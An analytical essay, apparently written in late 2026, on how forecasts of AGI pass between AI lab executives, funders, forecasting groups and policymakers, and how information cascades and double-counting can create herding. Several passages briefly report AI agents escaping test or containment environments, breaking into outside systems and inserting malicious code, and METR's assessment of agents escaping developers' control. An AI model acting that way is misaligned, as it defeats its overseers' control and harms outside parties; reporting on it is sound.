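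US Vice President J. D. Vance is the most prominent politician who seems to have read *AI 2027*. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Kokotajlo for The New York Times on 15 May 2025, and interviewed Vance a few days later. Vance reportedly said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. He didn't give its title, but he most likely meant *AI 2027*. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #117*, cited Vance that week as an example of the readers an essay might reach.

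Even if Vance read all of *AI 2027*, he may not have adopted its dates or conclusions. When Douthat asked whether the US could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance didn't dismiss the idea, but he worried that China would carry on. One LessWrong reader thought the scenario had failed, because Vance still saw AI mainly as a race with China, while another thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all.

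"Situational Awareness", a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, made a similar case for AGI by 2027. Ivanka Trump, an adviser in her father's first administration, publicly recommended it that September. She held no office at the time, so her recommendation shows that the essay reached people close to power, but not that any official relied on it.

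### Von der Leyen and the three chief executives

The spread of beliefs from developers to a policymaker is much better documented in the case of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In her speech at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in February 2025, she said that "some expect" models that approach human reasoning within a year. In her speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference that May, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought" AI would not approach human reasoning until around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

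Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible EU budget. The EU allocates 90% of its money years in advance and has less than 4% available for flexible use. She used AI as an example of how quickly plans can go out of date, and the example would have worked nearly as well if she had said 2030.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, used a freedom of information request to find out what the forecast was based on. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Commission eventually provided its sources, which were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The ICCL then published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. The letter had 73 signatories when it was published on 10 November, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists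 to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later, according to Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. Kris Shrishak works at the ICCL and signed the letter.

*AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) quotes the letter at length. The signatories described the three executives' statements as marketing driven by profit and ideology. They said that von der Leyen had damaged the EU's credibility by repeating such claims without independent scientific verification, and that such hype was feeding a speculative bubble. They wanted the Commission to examine companies' claims more carefully and seek impartial evidence.

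The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI in the following year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This is a fair account of why von der Leyen brought up AI, but it's hard to reconcile with her words "we expect". Her critics also exaggerated a little, since she said that AI would approach human reasoning, not that it would reach it.

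This link is strong because the Commission itself named the sources. It isn't quite conclusive, since officials answering a request months later might cite whatever best supports a sentence written for other reasons. But between February and May "some expect" became "we expect", and the public couldn't tell whose expectation it was. Anyone counting opinions after the May speech might have counted the European Commission's as a fourth, alongside those of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI, even though the Commission had no evidence of its own as far as the disclosure shows.

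The forecast did better than the letter's signatories would have expected. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. By then AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although models still made mistakes that few people would make, especially with images. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score precisely, but "next year" was clearly closer than "around 2050". A broad panel of experts might not have given the Commission a better forecast than the executives did. As late as 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts thought it unlikely that AI would help much with a problem like the Riemann hypothesis by 2040.

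The letter's complaint about sourcing is still valid. If progress had stalled in the summer of 2025, the same three executives might well have said the same things, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that the Commission could have detected the stall. But Amodei and Altman had seen models that nobody outside their companies had, so they were obvious people to consult. The Commission could reasonably have taken their forecasts seriously, said whose they were, and asked someone with less to gain whether they were plausible.

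Von der Leyen relied on chief executives again in September 2026, this time for a warning. She told the European Parliament in her annual address that the heads of the most advanced companies were telling the EU to slow down on AI that improves itself. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Amodei had called for a slowdown the week before, and Altman and Elon Musk had supported him. Amodei and Altman had also been two of the three sources for her 2025 forecast.

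She was more open about her sources in this speech, though Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) notes that she didn't name the executives. She also cited cases of AI agents escaping the environments built to contain them or inserting malicious code, which others can investigate without taking a chief executive's word for it. A call to slow down is harder to dismiss as marketing than a promise of rapid progress, although a company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it's powerful.

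Shrishak and Birhane argue that other European policymakers depend on the same executives. They cite a speech in which Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence and also endorsed Huang. This link is much weaker than the one to von der Leyen, because Wildberger could have got the idea elsewhere even if he admires Huang.

### Evidence that only the labs hold

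Some US officials and former officials know that they depend on companies for information about AI. When asked in IST's survey to name the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, many respondents pointed to the government's lack of in-house technical expertise. One described "dependence on industry voices, no independent capacity for evaluation". Others feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy for profit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say exactly how many people raised the problem, and the open-ended questions were optional, so it's unclear how widespread the worry is.

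Several of these respondents didn't believe what the companies told them. One said that companies "keep saying 'everything is possible'" while their models fail badly in national security work. But officials who distrust a claim and can't test it can do little except ignore it, or discount it by some arbitrary amount, as Eric Schmidt did, and still depend on it. Respondents said that the government had underinvested in testing for years and had no reliable way to measure what the most advanced models can do.

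Independent evaluators can help with this, but they often need the labs' data too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the risks from automating AI research, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this one.

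METR could make some of these criticisms because it had seen non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, the questions from the internal survey and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

The problem was more serious in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This bears directly on the disagreement about timelines, because people who expect AGI very soon often expect AI to accelerate its own development.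 But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's reason may well be good, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the risks worse. But outsiders can't check METR's estimate by redoing the analysis. METR's critical review in May suggests that its judgement is independent of Anthropic's, but its data comes from Anthropic, so anyone who cites its estimate is relying on one company's records.

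Some redactions matter less. METR also examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. It states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't see the missing material, but they know how much METR thinks it matters.

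### AI models as a common source

Policymakers increasingly ask AI models themselves for information. The research firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which puts AI about level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use it at least once a day, most often for background research on policies and issues.

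Republicans are somewhat more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% versus 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their perspectives (30% versus 23%). The survey covered policy topics in general, so it doesn't show how many people have asked a chatbot when AGI will arrive. Someone who did ask would probably get a summary of existing forecasts, including those of Altman, Amodei and Metaculus.

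People who use different models may still form dependent beliefs, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing among the wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

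Models also respond similarly to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest compared time to a weaver. Neither study tested forecasts about AI. But if models converge this much on metaphors, ministries that consult different chatbots about AGI may not be getting independent opinions.

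Shared training data is one likely cause, and people can exploit it deliberately. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train their models. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation, found that the archive's English-language content from a pro-Kremlin network had grown from 37 items to roughly 40,000 in a year. The lab also got a major open model to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. If enough websites repeated a forecast about AI, it could spread through models in the same way without anyone intending it.

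Readers can't always tell when an official document has drawn on a model. RTÉ reported that the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman after finding that a Commission reply to a document request contained at least one link generated with ChatGPT. Researchers who study policymakers also use models. IST used them to help identify themes in its respondents' written answers, although its staff then read the full text. *What Washington Says About AGI* used two models to find and score politicians' statements. The same models could therefore affect both policymakers' beliefs about AI and researchers' reports of those beliefs.

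### What the surveys haven't asked

None of the surveys discussed so far recorded where developers, funders and policymakers got their views on AI, so they can't show how far the three groups' sources overlap. The 2022 deference survey comes closest, but its respondents were forum users, and it predates *AI 2027* and METR's time horizons. IST, which asked 70 questions, could have learned a lot by also asking respondents what had most influenced their date for AGI.

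The answers would still miss some of the overlap, because people often don't know where an estimate originally came from. An official who takes the date 2032 from a colleague's briefing would name the colleague. The colleague might name *AI 2027*, and neither might realise they were both relying on METR.

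## How do money, hiring and social ties connect them?

Developers, funders and policymakers can develop similar beliefs about AI without copying anyone's estimates. Funders choose which questions researchers are paid to study, employers tend to hire people who share their premises, and people who disagree often leave or never apply.

Suppose 2,000 graduates have each thought about AI on their own, and half of them expect AGI by 2035. Of those 1,000, 200 apply for jobs in AI policy and 20 get one. The other 1,000 find the subject less urgent, so only 50 apply and four get a job. Five years later, 15 of the 20 are still in the field but only one of the four is, since it's hard to stay motivated when you don't share your colleagues' sense of urgency. Of the graduates who remain, 15 expect AGI by 2035 and one doesn't, although nobody has changed their mind.

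The employers in this made-up example favoured one group only slightly, hiring 10% of its applicants and 8% of the other group's. Nearly all of the imbalance came from who applied and who stayed. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it doesn't screen for beliefs, even if nearly all its staff agree.

### Fellows in Washington

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023), Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped to create the year before. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system for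 advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried more that the network would steer lawmakers' attention towards the risk of extinction and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation.

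Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot added that Horizon turns down donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes, and that some people who have worked at AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

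Bordelon found an August 2022 document that complicates the claim about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that suitable applicants could include people who shared its interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. By 2023, the line about shared interests was missing from Horizon's page. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it likely, but the line would probably have discouraged someone who considered catastrophic AI risk a fantasy from applying.

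Open Philanthropy also gave $15.5 million in spring 2023 to RAND, a think tank that advises the US government, including $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI. In the same month as the AI grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a proposal to license advanced AI, and he said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND said that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis and that the grants did not affect its recommendations.

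The timing doesn't prove RAND wrong. Alstott was already well known in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. It seems more likely that Open Philanthropy funded people who already held these views than that they adopted the views because of the grant. The senators, too, may have been worried before they heard from Alstott and others. Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already afraid.

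Horizon has since grown, and had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. It also runs a part-time programme that offers training and grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to move into AI policy, according to another of its adverts, *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*.

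In July 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service advertised a third programme, which places experienced staff in the executive branch to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to over $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Most fellows in the original programme earned $105,000 in 2023. The notice opens with the claims that AI capabilities are advancing rapidly and that the latest models have made the security implications clear. These claims are reasonable in an advert for this job, but people who reject them are less likely to apply.

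Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Of that, $11.8 million (39%) came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main donors. The couple's true share could be higher, because the next two funders on the list manage money for other donors, who may include them.

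Like Horizon, TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. It is now in its eleventh year and has placed 140 of them, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that takes them to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. A policymaker on one of those trips might well adopt the developers' timelines, whatever the think tank itself believes.

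Congress relies on these programmes partly because it has few experts of its own. In the 1990s it abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had cost $22 million a year. Zwetsloot has said he hopes that fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thinks the fellowships do some good but asks why Congress depends on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

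### People with several connections

Some people connect developers, funders and government through their careers. Zwetsloot was a contractor at OpenAI for a few months, then helped launch CSET, the Georgetown research institute that Helen Toner now runs. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money, including $55 million before its launch in 2019, and later incubated Horizon. Toner was on OpenAI's board while she was Horizon's unpaid secretary, a post she held until November 2023, according to the tax return on Charity Navigator.

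Jason Matheny was CSET's first director. He later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became head of RAND, and in September 2023 joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board at one point, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND said it had reviewed his role at Anthropic for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

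Paul Christiano led safety work at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Holden Karnofsky, who built up Open Philanthropy's AI programme, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and used to be Dario Amodei's roommate.

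The 2022 deference survey put Christiano and Karnofsky in the same cluster, and years of close contact could explain why their assumptions were so similar. But people who already agree are also more likely to work together, share a flat or marry, so the agreement may have led to the ties.

These ties haven't stopped people from disagreeing about policy. In 2023, Sam Altman and Matheny both supported licensing for advanced AI, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe a long argument among people worried about AI risk over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Some think the grant helped speed up a dangerous technology. Others think OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence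 over OpenAI's approach to safety.

DeepMind is an older example. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, who was then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Yudkowsky has since called for a halt to the kind of work DeepMind does.

### A community with its own institutions

Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". By this they mean a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined four places where the community forms and spreads its ideas:

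- web forums and career advice, which bring people in and tell them what to work on
- forecasting, which gives them estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how much to worry
- safety research, much of which they publish and discuss among themselves
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on the community's questions.

These connections can reinforce one another. A computer science student might join a reading group, decide to work on AI risk after getting career advice, take a job at a lab and follow the research on forums. By then, most of what she read about AI timelines, and most of the people she could discuss them with, would come from the same community. Even if she never adopted anyone else's forecast, she would have heard the arguments for short timelines many times and the best arguments against them rarely, if at all.

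*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is an ethnography based on observing what people did on forums, on forecasting platforms and in prize competitions. It reports that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Ethnography is well suited to studying how a community works, but it can't measure how much the community's workings changed anyone's beliefs. The researchers also chose not to look closely at parallel groups, such as the academics and activists who study AI's present harms, so we don't know whether the AI safety community is more insular than they are.

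In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described how outsiders get drawn into the community. She said that some computer science professors had accepted grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, to free themselves from a semester's teaching, and hadn't looked into the ideology behind the money. Others told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Ahmed sees this as a way for the community to extend its influence. Her account also suggests that people can take the community's money or enjoy its company while keeping their own views, at least for a while.

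The evidence is better that funders and employers affect what researchers study. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, quoted in Transformer, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a neural network, "misguided". He attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer also quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote that some language researchers took up the subject because of the demand for advisers: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

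Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for a small research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person". This is a sensible way to save time, and most small organisations probably do it. But if every team in a small field hires this way, newcomers with unusual views will find it hard to get in. Publication can filter views too. A former OpenAI researcher said the bar for claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides.

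Transformer warns that people in such a small community may mistake groupthink for truth. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into this field since January 2024. In this case, at least, Coefficient Giving's money paid for criticism of the network it supports.

The field's history offers a more innocent explanation for its closeness. For close to a decade hardly anyone else worked on the subject, and until recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Campos and Schiff point out that funders had no established courses, credentials or track records to rely on, so they had to back individuals and build the institutions themselves. Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field by 2023, which gave its strategic preferences a lot of influence. The few people working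 on a neglected problem would have come to know one another well whether or not they were right about it.

### Who pays for the surveys?

The people who measure beliefs about AI also get money from funders with a stake in the answers. Open Philanthropy helped fund LEAP, and the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited for now, supported IST's survey. The two surveys also share staff through the Forecasting Research Institute.

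The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile article in a conservative student newspaper, reports that Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's money. It also says Page Hedley, a senior adviser to the institute, is a leader of Guidelight AI Standards. Guidelight gave organisational support to an open letter in which about 1,300 lab employees asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. So at least one adviser to a major forecasting group also works for a cause that the group's forecasts could help or hurt.

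The surveys the funders paid for did not produce alarming results, though. LEAP's median expert expects AGI decades later than the heads of the labs do, and most of IST's respondents put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Sharing staff did not lead to agreement on when AGI will arrive, either.

Funders can still influence a survey by choosing its subject. IST asked about losing control of AI and about acceptable levels of risk. A funder more worried about the harm from delay might have asked how many deaths from disease a ten-year pause would cause. Both surveys could be conducted honestly, but a minister who saw only the first would get a different idea of what matters than one who saw only the second.

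The shared staff could also lead to shared mistakes. If the Forecasting Research Institute's way of wording questions about AGI tends to lead respondents to give later dates, it could do so in any survey the institute helps design. Similar results from the two surveys are therefore somewhat weaker confirmation than similar results from two unconnected teams.

There seems to be no evidence that a grant has changed anyone's estimate. Bordelon documents salaries, grants and meetings, but doesn't name a fellow or researcher whose timeline moved after receiving money. Someone could look for this effect by comparing forecasts that grantees published before and after their first grant with those of similar researchers who never got one. Many people in this field post their forecasts publicly, so the data may already exist.

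### Opposing networks

Groups other than those worried about catastrophic risk also have money and connections in Washington. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, compared with $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Transformer. These sums cover every issue the companies lobby on, but Meta's spending in 2025 alone nearly equals all recorded grants to Horizon over three years.

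AI companies, executives and investors have also given over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these donors back opposing sides. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes an early contest between Leading the Future and a network funded by Public First Action. Leading the Future, which was partly the idea of OpenAI executive Chris Lehane, had raised more than $50 million by March for candidates it calls "pro-AI". Public First Action's only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

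Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were likely to win anyway, while Public First's network spent $1.62 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary. If that money decided the race, it affected which beliefs are represented in Congress without changing any politician's mind.

The two sides of this political fight don't give ministers independent estimates of when AGI will arrive. Anthropic and OpenAI want different laws, but the heads of both companies expect AI to surpass people at most work very soon. Campaign Legal Center names Greg Brockman, who thinks GPT-6 Astra qualifies as AGI, as one of the donors.

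The Trump administration has been a more consistent opponent of the AI safety network. In December 2025, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The next month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that the US would "continue to push back against global AI governance" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Someone could hold those positions and still take catastrophic risk seriously, for example because they think regulation would help China. But by September 2026 the administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini (2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Critics called the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

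Each side now accuses the other of manufacturing opinion. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) traces warnings about AI to organisations that Anthropic's allies support. The Stanford Review goes further and alleges that effective altruists planned the campaign for a slowdown. Its evidence includes old jobs, political donations and an account on the Effective Altruism Forum. This shows that the people involved know one another, but not that they had a plan. A week before the lab employees' letter, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had also disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. That disclosure gave people reason to worry whether or not they belonged to these networks.

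### Resignations and dissent inside the labs

Some lab employees disagree with their employers. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

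Researchers who stay can also put pressure on their employers, because they are hard to replace. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. OpenAI also dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information. The summary presents the dismissals as the limit of the company's tolerance for dissent, though a company might dismiss people for mishandling such information whatever their opinions.

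These disputes show that people in the labs disagree about what to do, but they aren't much evidence of disagreement about timelines or risk. Amodei, who still runs the company, said he mostly agreed with Coxon, who resigned. When Coxon left, the two might have given similar answers to a survey limited to dates and probabilities.

Resignations can also make the remaining staff's views more alike. If the employees most worried about catastrophe leave, the average estimate of its likelihood inside the labs will fall and the range of estimates will narrow, even though nobody has reconsidered the evidence. The people who left may then join safety organisations or advise governments, and raise the average there.

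## How does shared information turn into herding?

An adviser who hears a well-informed colleague's forecast for when AGI will arrive should usually move their own forecast towards it. Herding means moving a stated forecast further towards other people's than your own evidence and theirs justify. People can do this without being lazy or dishonest. Economists have described several ways it can happen, each under particular conditions, and AI forecasting meets some of these conditions much better than others.

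### Copying choices

In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and stop revealing their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a manuscript submitted to one journal after another. A referee who knows that one journal has rejected it should lean towards rejection, and a referee who knows of two rejections should lean further. Eventually the referees' own opinions of the manuscript may stop mattering, though each new rejection still looks like further evidence against it.

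In a simple model of herding, advisers take turns answering yes or no to whether AI will reach some stated level before 2035. At first they all think the two answers equally likely. Each then studies the evidence privately and gets a reading that is right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the others'. Each adviser hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. An adviser who finds the evidence evenly balanced, counting both the private reading and the earlier answers, tosses a coin.

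Say the true answer is yes. The first adviser reports her reading, so she says yes 70% of the time. If the second adviser's reading matches her answer, he repeats it. If it doesn't, the two readings cancel out and he tosses the coin. The chance that both say yes is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 59.5%, and the chance that both say no is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 19.5%. They split the other 21% of the time, which leaves the third adviser in the same position as the first.

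Now suppose the first two advisers have both said yes, but the third adviser's own reading is no. The first yes must have come from a yes reading, which cancels hers. The second could have come from the coin, but it probably came from a yes reading too, so it makes yes the likelier answer. She calculates a 57% chance that the answer is yes, and says yes. She would have said yes whatever her reading, so the fourth adviser learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was. He says yes too, as does everyone after him.

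The first two advisers agree and start a wrong cascade 19.5% of the time and a right one 59.5% of the time, so 24.7% of cascades are wrong. When two advisers split, the process restarts, so splits don't change this share. 101 advisers answering in sequence therefore do barely better than one working alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If the 101 had written down their readings separately and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand. A minister who hears all 101 say yes should be only 75% confident, the same as after the first two, but may feel almost certain.

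Even when each adviser's reading is right 90% of the time, about 6% of cascades are wrong. Cascades also start quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when the private readings are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is less than 0.1%.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar result independently, using an example in which 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants. They all start out believing that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them then get a private tip in favour of B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels the first person's, so she goes by the starting odds and picks A. Everyone else follows, and all 100 eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better. If the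 second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him.

Strictly speaking, nobody in these examples herds, because each person changes their view exactly as much as the visible evidence warrants. But copying harms the people who come later, because they never find out what the copiers knew. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality" and shows that a group may do better if the first few people can't see one another's choices.

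Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile. However many advisers in a row say yes, their answers provide no more evidence than the first two did. Someone whose readings are right 80% of the time should therefore still say no if their own reading is no, and after that the next adviser's own reading matters again. People in a field caught in a cascade could thus change their minds quickly on modest news. Several AI forecasters changed their dates quickly in 2026, but the news about AI that year was substantial, so the speed alone doesn't show that there had been a cascade.

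Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. They used two urns, each holding three balls. One urn had two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other urn had the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Each student in turn then drew a ball in private, put it back and publicly guessed which urn it was, earning money for a correct guess. A single ball pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, close to the 70% in the example. The early guesses made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

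Later experiments cast doubt on whether people copy for the reasons in the theory. *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory* (Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein, 2005) notes that Huck and Oechssler contradicted Anderson and Holt on crucial points in 2000. In its larger repetition of the experiment, with 227 people, fewer than 10% could make the deductions the theory expects of them. This could make cascades less common, because someone who can't work out what the earlier guesses imply may just trust their own ball. It could also make cascades worse, if people mistake a long run of identical guesses for a large amount of evidence.

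People can give identical answers without being in a cascade. Each person may have been ready to disagree if their own evidence had been strong enough, in which case their agreement is informative. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Kariv (2004) separated the two cases by asking people what they believed as well as watching what they chose. Anyone surveying AI advisers could similarly ask what evidence would have changed their answers.

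### Counting one source several times

Suppose an adviser's own estimate for AGI is 2050, and a report says 2032. If he reads the report and has good reason to weight the two estimates equally, he should move to 2041. If he instead hears 2032 from two colleagues, doesn't realise that both got it from the report, and averages the three numbers, he gets 2038. With five colleagues he would get 2035, although the only evidence he has been given is still one report.

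The adviser will also be too confident. If his estimate and the report's each tend to miss by about ten years, and their errors are independent, the correct average would tend to miss by about seven years. Because he thinks he has three independent estimates, he will expect to miss by less than six years, but he has given the report too much weight and will tend to miss by about seven and a half.

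*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who talk to one another repeatedly but don't allow for having heard the same information before, a mistake the paper calls persuasion bias. As a result, a person's influence on the group depends partly on how well connected they are, as well as on how accurate they are.

Suppose eleven equally well-informed people each have a forecast date for advanced AI. One of them talks to all the others, who talk only to her. Every week, each person replaces their date with the average of their own and those of the people they talk to. They eventually agree, but although each person's starting date should count for 9% of the final answer, hers counts for 35%, because the others' dates come to reflect hers and she then counts them as new information. If she started at 2032 and the others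 at 2050, the equally weighted average would be about 2048, but they would settle on about 2044. She hasn't tried to mislead anyone, and she may not know how much influence she has.

The model also predicts that opinions on many separate issues will line up along a single scale, like left and right in politics. If that had happened in AI safety, you could predict someone's estimate of catastrophic risk from their timeline. But the timelines of safety leaders polled in February 2026 were a poor guide to their risk estimates. These leaders may be better at keeping track of repeated information than the people in the model, or they may not have been talking for long enough.

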